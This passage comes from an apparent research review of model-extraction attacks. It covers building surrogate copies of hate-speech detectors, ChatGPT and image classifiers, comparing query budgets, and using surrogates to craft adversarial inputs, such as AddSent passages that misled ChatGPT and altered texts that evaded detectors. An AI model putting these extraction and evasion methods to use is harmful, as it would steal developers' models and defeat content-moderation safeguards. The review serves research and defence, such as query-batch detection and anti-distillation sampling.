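| OpenAI moderation | RoBERTa | 93.6% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | BERT | 93.3% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| TweetHate | BERT | 93.3% | 92.2% | 92.8% |

No agreement score changed by more than 2 percentage points. The surrogates' accuracy on the new texts is less certain because, unlike agreement, it depends on the true labels. A language model supplied those labels, and they differed from human annotators' labels on about 12% of a sample.

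But the test may have been easy, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. The language models had answered each prompt three times, so a random split probably put similar texts in both sets. The original study also found that detectors were less accurate on posts written by people, so a surrogate that agrees with Perspective on 95% of machine-written texts might agree less often on real posts.

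Becker and colleagues also trained RoBERTa surrogates on 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 texts. The attack generally worked better with larger training sets. Results varied more with smaller sets, especially for TweetHate. Some of this variation depended on which 120 hateful texts the researchers used to test the attack. Texts altered using the surrogates evaded the original detectors less often than they evaded the surrogates, but all three detectors remained vulnerable.

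Access to both commercial detectors was free, although rate limits slowed the queries. At Perspective's limit of one request per second, labelling all 7,282 texts would take about two hours. Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers won't be able to compare new surrogates with it after that.

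## Large language models: copying one task or general ability

A large language model responds to almost any written request, so an attacker has to decide how much of it to copy. Some copy one task, such as answering questions about a passage, and others try to copy the model's general ability. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that general copying needs queries on many subjects and usually a much larger budget. They consider attackers who target one valuable skill the more pressing threat. This fits the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026, which targeted coding and other skills.

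In these studies, the attacker usually sees only the target's text output, not its probabilities. The surrogate is normally a smaller public model that the attacker fine-tunes (trains further) on the target's answers.

### Model Leeching in 2023

Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, copied how ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions about short passages. They took the questions from SQuAD, a public collection of about 100,000 questions whose answers are phrases from a given passage. Krishna and colleagues had already copied BERT-based models on the same kind of task.

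Each query placed a passage and a question in a template with four rules. ChatGPT had to give only the exact words of the answer, add the sentence that contained them, put both in a machine-readable format, and reply "UNSURE" if it could not answer. Chat models tend to surround a short answer with explanation, which would have made the replies hard to use as labels.

The 100,000 prompts produced 83,335 usable answers. The other 17% failed because of service errors or faulty replies. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. The researchers trained surrogates on 76,130 of them and kept 7,205 for testing.

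The best surrogate, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Its F1 agreement with ChatGPT, which also counts partial matches, was 0.87. The surrogate matched SQuAD's reference answers 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

SQuAD comes with correct answers, so the researchers could also train the same public models without querying ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers instead raised exact agreement with ChatGPT by at most 10.49% and F1 agreement by at most 5%. Most of the agreement therefore came from learning to do the task well. The queries would be more useful to an attacker who had passages and questions but no answers. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would charge $3,600 for the same work.

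The researchers then used the surrogate to prepare adversarial passages with AddSent, an existing method that adds a false but fluent sentence resembling the question. In one example, the passage reports a prediction by the Woods Hole Research Center about the Amazon forest. The added sentence attributes a similar prediction about "the Bezos forest" to Stark Industries, and ChatGPT answered "Stark Industries".

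AddSent alone succeeded against ChatGPT 26% of the time. Birch and colleagues then generated a wider variety of added sentences, kept those that worked best on the surrogate and sent them to ChatGPT. The success rate rose by 26% on the surrogate and 11% on ChatGPT. These appear to be percentage points, which would bring the rate on ChatGPT to about 37%. They do not report how well the sentences would have worked on ChatGPT if they had been chosen with a model trained on SQuAD's own answers, so some of the gain might have been possible without the 100,000 queries.

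Later researchers have copied other single tasks. *JudgeStealer* (2026), for example, copies a model's ability to judge other models' answers. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024), Liang, Ye and colleagues copied commercial models, one task at a time, into a surrogate with 8 billion parameters. At turning data into sentences, the surrogate performed about as well as a target they estimated to have 175 billion parameters. On translation and question answering, which require more knowledge, it scored up to 3 percentage points lower than the target.

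Their attack, LoRD, also trains the surrogate on its own answers. For each query, the surrogate writes two answers, and the attacker checks which one becomes more likely as the surrogate learns from the target. Training then favours that answer. The researchers argue that this saves queries because the surrogate explores alternative answers itself. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, prompts of length $N_Q$ and answers of length $N_R$, covering every possible prompt and answer would take on the order of $V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}$ queries. They estimate $V^{N_Q} \cdot C$ for LoRD, where $C$ is a constant. No attacker could send that many queries in either case, so the estimates are a reason to expect savings but cannot be used to predict their size.

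### Six attacks with the same budget

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compared LoRD, Model Leeching and four other attacks, each with a budget of 1,000 queries. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model that the researchers treated as a black box, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

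The benchmark divides an attack into four stages: choosing the queries, collecting the target's answers, training the surrogate and testing it. The attacks differ in how they choose the queries and train the surrogate.

| Attack | Queries | What the surrogate learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Shared pool | The target's full answers |
| LoRD | Shared pool | The target's answers and its own ranked answers |
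| SODA | Shared pool | Pairs in which the target's answer is preferred to a surrogate's |
| GAD | Shared pool | Feedback from a second model that learns to tell the two models' answers apart |
| Model Leeching | Pool questions placed in templates | Short answers extracted from the target's replies |
| QEDKS | Its own, built from three seed questions | The target's full answers |

Of the pool's 100,000 queries, 80% are real users' requests to chatbots and the rest are questions from 11 public datasets. The first four attacks send the same 1,000 queries.

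QEDKS expands its three seeds with 498 template questions and 499 follow-up questions based on the target's answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a defence paper, describes this style of attack as a loop in which the attacker builds each query from people, things or concepts mentioned in the previous answer.

Liu and colleagues measured three outcomes separately, including capability and behavioural fidelity. Capability is average accuracy on six public tests, including school science, general knowledge and mathematics. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the surrogate's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts match the target's. They measured this with BERTScore, which compares words by meaning and so gives credit for paraphrases. On their scale, identical answers score 1 and unrelated answers score around 0 or below.

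Their measure of output quality is repetition, the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones in the same answer:

$$\text{Rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct four-word sequences}}{\text{all four-word sequences}}$$

"The cat sat on the cat sat on" contains five such sequences, of which four are distinct, so its score is 0.2. A low score does not mean an answer is correct.

| Attack, 1,000 queries | Average accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Fidelity | Repetition |
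|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

No attack came first on all three measures. Model Leeching had nearly the highest average accuracy but the lowest fidelity, probably because it trains on short answers, so the surrogate stops writing like the target. Birch and colleagues designed it for one task, so a varied pool may not suit it. GAD had the best mathematics score, but more than half of the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats.

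The more elaborate training methods did not reliably help. LoRD scored almost 4 percentage points below SeqKD, which trains on the target's answers. SODA was level with SeqKD in this comparison, although *SODA* (2026) reports that the method matches or exceeds leading methods that keep sampling new answers from the surrogate, and trains ten times as fast.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. In a later experiment with the same models and budget, SeqKD scored 58.29%, 2.8 points lower than in the table.

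### Results from 100 to 10,000 queries

Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Measure | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Accuracy | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| | Fidelity | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| | Repetition | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.464 |
| SODA | Accuracy | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| | Fidelity | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
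| | Repetition | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.406 |
| Model Leeching | Accuracy | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| | Fidelity | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| | Repetition | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| QEDKS | Accuracy | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |
| | Fidelity | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| | Repetition | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.123 |

Using a hundred times as many queries improved accuracy for only one of the four attacks, SODA, and by only 0.58 points. QEDKS kept its fidelity but lost about 2 points of accuracy. Fidelity fell sharply for the other three, and SeqKD and SODA also became far more repetitive.

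These results do not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a large model, because the surrogates probably scored about the same before training. The benchmark does not include scores from before training, but 100 queries allow few updates. SeqKD goes through its data once and updates the surrogate after every 32 examples, so it makes only three or four updates. QEDKS and Model Leeching make about a dozen. All four surrogates also had similar scores with 100 queries, as one would expect if training had barely changed them.

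Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same developer and model family as the target, could probably do most of these tests already. If so, most of the accuracy and fidelity in the tables was there before the attacks began. Training on up to 10,000 answers then added almost nothing and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and used the same adapter settings at every budget. Different settings might have prevented some of the decline.

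The surrogate's starting point also affected the ranking. In their defence experiments, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, to copy Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With 1,000 queries and no defence, QEDKS reached 63.34% accuracy and SeqKD 57.62%, whereas SeqKD had been 2 points ahead with the Llama models. SeqKD's fidelity was −0.019, compared with 0.337 when it was used with the Llama models.

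But QEDKS was easier to detect than SeqKD. Two of three detectors flagged every batch of 50 QEDKS queries. No detector flagged more than 5% of SeqKD's batches, because those queries came from the pool and looked like ordinary traffic.

### Style and knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued that surrogates made by training small public models on ChatGPT's answers had learned its style but gained little of its knowledge or problem-solving ability. They were disputing reports from several groups in 2023 that such models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

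The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), describes surrogates with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers collected most of this text without queries, because ChatGPT users had already posted their conversations online.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best surrogate's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The surrogate also learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 81% afterward. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. But the surrogate did not improve on tests of factual knowledge, programming or mathematics, and some scores fell as the researchers trained it on more conversations.

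Surrogates trained for one task did much better. The researchers used 6,000 synthetic examples for factual questions and ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages for summarisation. The summary score in the next table measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model and training data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 17 | 22.1 |
| 7 billion, broad conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
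| 7 billion, targeted data | 22 | 29.2 |
| 13 billion, untrained | 20 | 27.3 |
| 13 billion, broad conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| 13 billion, targeted data | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

For the larger model, targeted training closed 64% of the gap to ChatGPT on factual questions and half of the gap on summaries. Summarizing the finding as "imitation copies style rather than knowledge" therefore overstates even the original results. The factual test also requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can lose points even when it contains the correct fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational training data conflicted with the tests.

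They reasoned that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which used roughly 1,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to bring out what it already knows. On this view, a stronger starting model helps more than extra answers from the target. They acknowledged that better ways of choosing queries might change the result.

The attack in *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) starts from a few questions about a subject and asks the target to suggest new directions along with each answer. For example, a question about the symptoms and diagnosis of multiple sclerosis might lead to one about the same disease during pregnancy. The attack rotates among the starting topics so that no single topic uses up the budget.

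The researchers collected 500 question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4.1 for each subject and trained three sizes of Qwen3.5. Unlike the benchmark, this study includes the untrained models. The table shows the average of three tests in each subject.

| Subject and surrogate size | Untrained | QEDKS | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 2 billion parameters | 30.9% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 45.2% | 47.8% | 48.9% |
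| Medicine, 9 billion | 49.9% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Cybersecurity, 2 billion | 70.7% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Cybersecurity, 4 billion | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Cybersecurity, 9 billion | 77.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

MapSteal improved the untrained model on all 18 combinations of test and size, and QEDKS improved it on 17. A third method, EvoKD, made the surrogate worse on ten of them, so training on 500 answers does not always improve a surrogate.

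Using a larger model helped more than training on MapSteal's answers in medicine, but less in cybersecurity. In medicine, moving from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 14 percentage points, while training the smaller model added 5. In cybersecurity, the 4-billion-parameter model with this training beat the 9-billion-parameter model without it.

Some of MapSteal's score gains may come from bringing out knowledge the surrogates already had rather than teaching them new facts, as Gudibande and colleagues would predict. In a preliminary medical test, Li and colleagues reworded 179 questions that a surrogate had answered incorrectly, and it then answered 129 correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that the surrogate often had the relevant knowledge even when its first answer was wrong.

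The 2023 claim has held up better for general ability than for single subjects. The October 2026 benchmark provides no evidence that 10,000 varied queries greatly improve an already capable surrogate. In a narrow subject, a few hundred well-chosen queries can raise test scores by several percentage points, though the surrogate may not have learned new facts.

### Counting tokens instead of queries

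Query counts are a poor way to compare these attacks. Each answer in Model Leeching is a phrase and a sentence, while an answer in the 2026 benchmark could be up to 1,536 tokens long. Birch and colleagues also suggest putting several questions in one query, which would lower the number of queries without reducing what the attacker learns.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) counted tokens and queries separately in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Services usually charge by the token, while limits on the number of requests determine how long an attack takes.

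With OpenAI's approval, the attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered one layer of OpenAI's ada model almost exactly, apart from an unknown linear transformation. It used the scores that the service returned for possible next words. The other layers remained unknown, so the attack did not produce a working surrogate. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

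The attack used just under 20 million very short queries and cost about $4, while Model Leeching spent $50 on 100,000 queries. Each Model Leeching query cost up to 2,500 times as much, partly because the two models had different prices.

To convert a query budget $B$ into tokens, multiply it by the average length of a prompt, an answer and any hidden reasoning:

$$\text{tokens} = B \times (\ell_{\text{prompt}} + \ell_{\text{answer}} + \ell_{\text{hidden}})$$

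Take two invented attacks with no hidden reasoning. The first asks for short answers about passages, and the second asks for long explanations.

| | Short answers | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per prompt | 200 | 50 |
| Tokens per answer | 20 | 1,500 |
| Total tokens | 22 million | 15.5 million |
| Answer tokens available for training | 2 million | 15 million |

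The first attack sends ten times as many queries as the second but uses only 1.4 times as many tokens, and the second gives the attacker 7.5 times as much text to train on.

Hidden reasoning can also raise the total. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some services charge for these steps without showing them in full. If the target in the second attack produced 3,000 hidden tokens per answer, the total would rise from 15.5 million to 45.5 million tokens, but the attacker would receive no additional text. The surrogate would also have to learn from the final answers alone.

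Failed requests can make even a token count misleading. MapSteal counts only successful answers toward its budget of 500 and records retries separately. Model Leeching counts all 100,000 prompts, although only 83,335 gave usable answers. A fair comparison would need the number of requests, the number of usable answers and the tokens used by both.

Most chat services choose each word partly at random, which makes them harder to copy. The same prompt can produce different answers, so an attacker may learn something from repeating it. Randomness also limits fidelity, since even ChatGPT's second answer to a prompt did not always have the same form as its first. Liu and colleagues avoided this randomness in their benchmark by always taking the target's most likely next word.

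Diao and colleagues propose using this randomness against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, every account receives the same random sequence of answers. Each customer's answers are still as random as normal, but an attacker with $K$ accounts and $T$ queries per account receives only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. With 50 accounts and 200 queries each, the attacker pays for 10,000 queries but gets 200 distinct answers. The bound on the surrogate's generalisation error, the gap between its error on the collected answers and on new ones, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so it is about seven times as large in this example. When customers write their own prompts, the defence links only the answers to similar prompts, so it works best against an attacker who is copying a narrow task.

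## Why the query budgets differ

The seven attacks in the table below sent between about 1,500 and 20 million construction queries. No two gave the attacker the same data, output and starting model and also measured success the same way.

| Attack and target | Output seen | Seed data | Crafted data | Construction queries | Queries per target training sample | Surrogate's starting weights | Result |
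|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues: hosted digit classifier | Hard label | 100 or 150 digits | Digits altered along the surrogate's gradients | 6,400 to 9,600 | 0.13 to 0.19 | Random | 79% to 84% of adversarial examples transferred |
| Orekondy and colleagues: four image classifiers | Probabilities | Unrelated public photographs | None | 60,000 | 1.8 to 10 | ImageNet | 81% to 96% of the target's accuracy |
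| Yu and colleagues: six commercial image classifiers | Probabilities | Photographs relevant to the task | The same photographs, altered | 1,500 to 3,320 | Not known | ImageNet or faces | 97% to 99% of the target's accuracy |
| Truong and colleagues: CIFAR-10 classifier | Probabilities | None | Generated images | 20 million | 400 | Random | 92% of the target's accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues: speech services | Transcript and confidence score | None | Synthetic speech for ten phrases | About 1,500 | Not known | Paired with a public speech model | 4 to 10 of ten commands worked, depending on the service |
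| Krishna and colleagues: four text models | Mostly probabilities | Wikipedia, or none | Altered sentences or random words | 9,427 to 392,702 | 1 | BERT | 87% to 98% of the target's score, with one failure |
| Birch and colleagues: ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | Text | Public passages and questions | The same questions in a template | 100,000 | Not known | RoBERTa | 73% of answers identical |

Dividing each query budget by the size of the target's training set removes some of the differences. Krishna and colleagues' largest budget is more than 40 times their smallest, but each equals the number of examples in the target's training set. They chose this one-to-one ratio in advance, so it doesn't show how many queries the attack needed.

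### Budgets in 47 papers on image classifiers

In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues compiled the query counts in 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, typically between 0.01 and 1 per training sample. Data-free attacks used millions, which the researchers put at 100 or more per training sample. One exception is Truong and colleagues' attack on a house-number classifier, which used 27 queries per training sample.

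Very few experiments use between 50,000 and 100,000 queries, or between 500,000 and 1 million. The supply of images explains part of this pattern. An attacker with real photographs usually stops when they run out, and CIFAR-10, which 38 of the 47 papers used for a target, has 50,000 training images. A generator can produce images indefinitely. A budget of 50,000 may therefore reflect the size of a public dataset more than the number of queries the attack requires.

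The same study sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. It distinguishes four levels of data, three kinds of output, and whether the surrogate has the target's architecture, which makes 24 combinations. A quarter of them have no papers, and none has more than 11. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within one combination. Even then, transferability scores can't be compared, because the maximum perturbation ranges from 0.01 to 0.9 across papers.

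The 24 combinations leave out pretraining because too few papers report it. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights, and only seven state this for the target. Two papers in the same combination can therefore differ in pretraining, which changes the number of queries considerably.

Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each one with 180 surrogates. One target was SimpleNet, a small network with 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, one trained from scratch (93.61%) and one pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%). The attacker always received hard labels and had a budget of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000 queries.

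### Closeness and complexity of the attacker's data

The researchers compared images from three sources: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a public dataset with the same ten classes) and Stable Diffusion. The surrogate was a pretrained ResNet-18 in every case, and the table gives its agreement with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 photographs | CINIC-10 photographs | Generated pictures |
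|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

With CINIC-10, the attacker needed 5,000 queries to match what 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs achieved. Interpolating between the rows for all three targets suggests that CINIC-10 requires roughly four to eight times as many queries. Generated pictures did worse, and even 45,000 of them produced a poorer copy than 1,000 photographs from the target's own collection.

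Querying with unrelated photographs can produce a surrogate that matches the target model less closely. *Attackers Can Do Better* cites an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which 8,000 hard-label queries gave 59.9% agreement between the two models when the attacker used original data, but only 32.2% with unrelated data.

The researchers attribute part of the difference between CINIC-10 and the generated pictures to complexity, or how hard the images are to classify. They measured this by testing each surrogate on held-out images from the attacker's own source. Surrogates trained on CINIC-10 scored lower on CINIC-10 than on the real test set, so CINIC-10 is the harder collection. Surrogates trained on generated pictures scored much higher on generated pictures than on real photographs. The researchers conclude that data harder than the target's serves an attacker better than easier data.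 But they tested only one source of each kind, and the easier one was also artificial, so realism may matter as much as complexity.

Easy data also makes it hard for an attacker to know when to stop. As the number of generated pictures rose from 1,000 to 45,000, agreement on held-out generated pictures rose only from 91.2% to 92.9%, while agreement on real photographs rose from 66.3% to 77.3%. An attacker with no real photographs could measure only agreement on generated pictures, and might stop at 1,000 queries believing the copy was nearly finished.

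### Hard and soft labels

Pal and colleagues' ActiveThief attack needed about three times as many queries to reach similar agreement when the target returned only hard labels instead of probabilities. According to the figures collected in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the attack reached 77.3% agreement with a CIFAR-10 classifier after 10,000 queries that returned probabilities. With hard labels, it reached 64.2% after the same number of queries and 78.4% after 30,000.

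The effect of hard labels varies a great deal between attacks. InverseNet, which is designed to reconstruct images like the target's training data, lost only 2.4 percentage points with hard labels at 10,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries with hard labels for some of the models they extracted.

The success of direct query attacks also depends heavily on what the target model returns. Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 black-box attacks, compared attacks that try to make the model predict one chosen wrong class. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack, which received only the predicted class, succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that received the probability of every class almost always succeeded.

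Extra information helps an attack only if its method can use it. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack to a service that returns the top class and its confidence score. The adapted attack mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored the score.

### Pretrained weights

*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) repeated the random version of Knockoff Nets with surrogates that started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogates did much worse, even when they had the target's architecture and the attacker queried the target with its own training images. The paper concludes that an attacker without pretrained weights needs a much higher query budget for a comparable result. When both models start from the same public weights, the surrogate already has many of the features the target uses.

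The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* allow a rough estimate of how many more queries a surrogate needs when it is trained from scratch rather than pretrained. The table gives the query budgets at which SimpleNet, trained from scratch, matched the agreement that a pretrained ResNet-18 reached with 1,000 queries. Agreement is measured against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| Query images | ResNet-18 after 1,000 queries | Queries SimpleNet needed to match it |
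|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | Between 10,000 and 20,000 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | About 10,000 |
| Generated pictures | 66.3% | Between 20,000 and 45,000 |

Pretraining cut the number of queries by at least 90% in each case, and by more when the images were poor. Some of the gap also comes from differences in the design of the two surrogates.

The target's own pretraining mattered much less. *Attackers Can Do Better* tested two ResNet-34 targets that differed only in whether they were pretrained. After 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 photographs, the pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate agreed with one target on 93.4% of test images and with the other on 95.4%. Atli and colleagues had found that surrogates were 27 to 40 percentage points less accurate when the target was a small network trained from scratch. Most of that gap therefore probably came from something else, such as the small targets'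 design. The query images may also have contributed, because their attacker sent unrelated ImageNet photographs, and two networks that both learned from ImageNet may respond to those similarly.

A mismatch in pretraining between surrogate and target sharply reduced their agreement when the query images were generated. After learning from 45,000 generated images, SimpleNet agreed with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 68.3% of test images but with the pretrained one on only 51.0%. With real CIFAR-10 photographs, the difference was about 1 point. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the surrogate the same way as the target, but this seems to matter mainly when the query images are poor.

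They also advise choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data instead of one that matches the target. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.5% agreement with the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, while a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 78.7%. With 45,000 photographs, the two surrogates did equally well. A larger surrogate is therefore a poor choice for a small budget, even if its architecture matches the target's exactly.

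### Public models in place of queries

An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may not need any construction queries. Suya and colleagues tested this with the Square Attack, a direct attack that searches at random for an alteration that works. On its own, the attack needed an average of 2,317 queries per image.

The attacker was then given four ready-made local models. The attacker first made an adversarial example on these models and tried it on the target, and used the Square Attack only if that example failed.

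| Attack | Success | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which uses local models to guide its search | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Local models first, then the Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Trying the local models first cut the average by 95%, to 117 queries per image. That saving is plausible if about 19 in 20 images transferred at the first attempt and the rest each needed the usual 2,317 queries.

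These are all per-example queries, and the attacker does not train a surrogate. Building a surrogate with 6,000 queries would take as many queries as attacking about 51 images this way.

The saving depends on having suitable public models. Suya and colleagues group this kind of attack with those where the attacker's data closely resemble the target's, and note that transfer can be much less successful without that overlap. The target in this test also returned every probability. An attacker facing an unusual task, or a service that returns only labels, will probably see a smaller saving.

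### A data-free attack with 10,000 queries

*Attackers Can Do Better* also used public models to avoid the millions of queries that data-free attacks usually need. The attacker had no photographs, so it generated 45,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion and used active learning to choose which ones to send to the target. The table gives the surrogate's agreement with each target after 10,000 queries, or 0.2 per training sample.

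| Target | Pictures chosen at random | Pictures chosen by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 70.6% | 75.6% |

The surrogate was 78.5% accurate with 10,000 queries when the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Doubling the budget added less than half a point. Beetham and colleagues' hard-label surrogate reached 78.7% after 20 million queries, and other hard-label attacks reached 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million. The small budget is therefore enough for a mediocre copy, but these experiments don't show that it could produce a good one.

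For the two ResNet-34s, agreement was slightly higher after querying 10,000 selected pictures than after querying all 45,000. For SimpleNet, agreement was 2.6 points lower with the selected pictures. Differences of a few points are uncertain, however, since agreement from randomly chosen pictures against the pretrained target fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as the budget grew from 5,000 to 20,000 queries.

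The attacker had a lot of help that the query count doesn't include. It had a pretrained generator, a pretrained surrogate and the names of the ten classes, and it wrote prompts for those classes. The bird prompts listed about 30 kinds, from ostriches to nuthatches, because the plain prompt kept producing birds of the same size and colour.

The three targets gave generated pictures the class named in the prompt 88% to 97% of the time, so the prompts also supplied most of the labels. The study does not report the obvious comparison, a surrogate trained with only the prompts' classes as labels.

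The budget also appears to leave out the queries used to evaluate the surrogate. The researchers measured agreement on 5,000 held-out pictures, which requires the target's answer to each one. Counting these would raise the total from 10,000 to 15,000, and the smallest budget from 1,000 to 6,000.

*DiMEx* explains why a pretrained generator saves many queries. An untrained generator spends thousands of queries on images close to random noise before it produces anything useful. DiMEx starts with a pretrained diffusion model and reached 52.1% agreement with a house-number classifier after 2,000 queries, over 16% better than attacks without a pretrained generator. This is far below the 95.2% accuracy that Truong and colleagues reached on house numbers with 2 million queries.

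### Difficulty of the task

Moshruba and Parsa ran Papernot and colleagues' attack on three tasks, using the same number of seed images, the same budget of 102,400 hard-label queries and nearly the same network for each. The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as the MNIST digit collection, with small greyscale images in ten classes. The table covers their ordinary (non-spiking) target models.

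| Task | Target accuracy | Agreement on test images | Agreement on random noise | Transfer, any change of label | Transfer, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5% | 96.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Clothing | 92.5% | 77.5% | 66.3% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 24.4% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |

Agreement on test images was almost 19 points lower for clothing than for digits, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of classes. It was another 53 points lower for CIFAR-10, where a hundred altered photographs offer too little variety.

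Many researchers test their attacks on easy tasks. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 45 of the 47 papers used images of digits or clothing, or CIFAR-10, while only eight used CIFAR-100. They cite one attack that used noise to copy a digit classifier but failed on CIFAR-10.

The targets in the table also became less accurate as the tasks became harder, and this makes high agreement more difficult to reach. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $p$ is the surrogate's agreement where the target is right, and $q$ is its agreement where the target is wrong, then

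$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q.$$

*Attackers Can Do Better* found that, with 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and matching architectures, surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the formula gives an overall agreement of $0.936 \times 0.984 + 0.064 \times 0.211 = 0.935$. A target that makes fewer mistakes is therefore easier to copy faithfully.

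A surrogate's fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, although the researchers describe that accuracy as a limit. Nothing in the formula prevents a surrogate from learning the target's mistakes too. In one of their tests, the surrogate agreed with its target, SimpleNet, on 91.95% of images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the ResNet-18 surrogates agreed more often with more accurate targets, but their own accuracy was almost the same for all three targets, between 95.3% and 95.4% after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 photographs. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were harder to copy, but they reported the surrogate's accuracy, not its agreement with the target. They also used a small surrogate without pretraining on a task with 1,000 classes. The two findings may therefore not conflict. With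 just three targets, *Attackers Can Do Better* can't establish a general rule about which models are easiest to copy.

### Copying part of a model

An attacker may need to copy only some of what a model does. *I Stolenly Swear* reports that Okada and colleagues trained surrogates to copy an image classifier on a subset of its classes. These surrogates scored higher than ones that tried to copy every class with the same query budget.

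Some of that advantage comes from the easier test, since a model makes fewer mistakes distinguishing three classes than ten. Even so, the result suggests why attacks on very large systems can use few queries. Chen and colleagues needed about 1,500 queries for ten spoken phrases, a tiny part of what a speech service can transcribe. Gudibande and colleagues' language-model surrogates likewise did better when they copied a single task.

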